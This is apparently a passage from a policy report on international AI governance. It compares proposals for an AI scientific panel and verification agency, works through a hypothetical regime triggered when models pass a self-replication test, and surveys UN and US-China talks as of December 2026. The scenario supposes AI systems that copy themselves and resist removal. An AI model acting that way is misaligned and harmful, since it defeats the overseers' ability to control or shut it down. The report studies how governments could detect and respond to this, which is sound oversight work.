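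Two weeks later, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented American state laws and a future national standard as the groundwork for a global framework. That would be quicker than starting with a treaty, but other countries would be adopting rules they had not helped write.

A September statement by 21 countries and the European Commission includes the clearest official version of a combined design. It asks UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

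| Function | Ho and colleagues | Belfield | Altman's forum | 21-country statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Separate commission | Existing scientific reports | Experts within the forum | Outside experts, shared incident reports |
| Set standards | Governance organisation | Agency and national regulators | Forum | New body |
| Check compliance | Possibly the same organisation | Agency, later with data-centre audits | Left open | New body |
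| Reason to take part | Access to AI, import restrictions | Access to chips | Access to AI | Access to expertise and evaluation |

### A dangerous capability in a combined system

Suppose governments, including the United States and China, have set up a scientific panel and a verification agency to deal with AI systems that can copy themselves and resist removal. They have agreed that once a model completes four of the five steps in a standard replication test, its developer must pause work on it and admit inspectors.

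The panel reports in the spring that the best agents can complete three steps and are improving quickly at the fourth. It relies mainly on developers' publications, so the models it describes may be several months old. The agreement would therefore have to require tests of models that developers use internally as well as those they sell.

In the summer a new model completes four steps, and somebody has to declare that the trigger has been met. Giving this power to the panel would make it a political target. A government that expected a finding to halt its leading company could fight over appointments, delay the report or withhold money. The methyl bromide dispute concerned only a pesticide. Even appointing a purely advisory AI panel provoked opposition. Desmarais (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

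It would be safer to limit the panel to judging, once a year, whether the test still measures the danger. The agency's examiners would run the test and announce the score. Governments would put pressure on the examiners too, but it is harder to dispute whether a model completed four steps than to dispute the wording of a paragraph.

Mistaken alarms would still do damage. Suppose the agency tests 20 harmless models a year and the test wrongly fails 5 per cent of them. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is:

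*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent*

If a second laboratory has to confirm each failure, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 5 per cent, provided the two laboratories' errors are independent. But if each test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, requiring both to agree reduces the share caught to 64 per cent. Two laboratories with similar methods would often make the same mistakes, so the real figures would lie between these and the figures for a single test. The agency could limit the disruption from false alarms by making the first pause automatic but short, perhaps 30 days, and requiring a vote to extend it.

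Inspectors then visit the developer to examine the model, its training records and the security around it, and to find out whether copies are running elsewhere. The developer's government might object that the same computers are also used for military work. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would need approval from 30 of the executive council's 51 members. If an AI agency needed such a vote before each inspection, a developer would have days or weeks to move files.

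Inspectors may learn things that the agency cannot publish. Suppose the model completed the fourth step by exploiting an unknown flaw in a cloud company's software. Publishing the details would help attackers and might reveal the developer's methods. If the agency withholds them, the panel cannot use its best evidence in a public report. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the first International AI Safety Report had no way to take in classified or proprietary data, and linking a panel to an agency would not by itself create one.

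The IAEA gives its members a confidential annual report on safeguards and publishes a short statement of its conclusions. An AI agency could do the same. It could also let a few members of the scientific panel examine its records under a duty of secrecy and say publicly whether the evidence supported its conclusions. Everyone else would have to trust them. Governments would probably argue over who was chosen, and countries without a national in the group might doubt the result.

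The last step, the response by states, can take longer than all the others. The IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. At the rate METR most recently estimated, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double about ten times in that interval. The United States and China can also veto any Security Council resolution against themselves. States can act too soon as well. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, about two weeks after the head of the IAEA said that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

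Governments could write the response into the agreement, such as cutting off chip supplies to a country that refuses an inspection. They would also need a rule for ending the pause, such as repeating the test after the developer improves its controls. Even then, the system works only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four succeed only about two times in three.

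### What exists in December 2026

The UN panel has published a preliminary report and a brief. "The science is here," Guterres said at the report's launch, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). As of early December, the panel has no agency to work with, because no international body can inspect a frontier developer or verify a limit on AI. Governments have not started formal negotiations to create one.

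The UN's other new institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the General Assembly created along with the panel. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. By either count, far more countries took part than in a G7 summit.

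The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs rather than an agreement among governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise and wide-ranging effects, unequal access to it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these is a limit on AI or a way to verify that a limit is being followed. EJIL:Talk! also found that participants said very little about where states might address risks to peace and security. Participants were divided even on human rights, since the statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention them.

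The most useful recurring theme was access to AI. A similar concern about who would pay brought China and India into the ozone treaty, and many governments that care little about loss of control might accept inspections in exchange for computing power and training. The Dialogue could help shape such a bargain when it meets again in New York in May 2027. But these resources belong mostly to American companies, and the US government has shown little interest in a UN process.

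Separately, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Both governments said the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it took place or whether the incident channel is working yet.

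On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance, they discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. American officials said the two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

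An incident channel is a modest step, but a similar channel has become more useful over time. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which would send each other notices of missile launches. By mid-1988 the centres were also carrying notifications required by the treaty on medium-range missiles, and they later did the same for New START. An AI channel could develop similarly if the two governments first agreed on what counts as an incident and then used the channel for routine reports as well as emergencies. It would still carry only what each side chose to disclose until they agreed to some form of verification.
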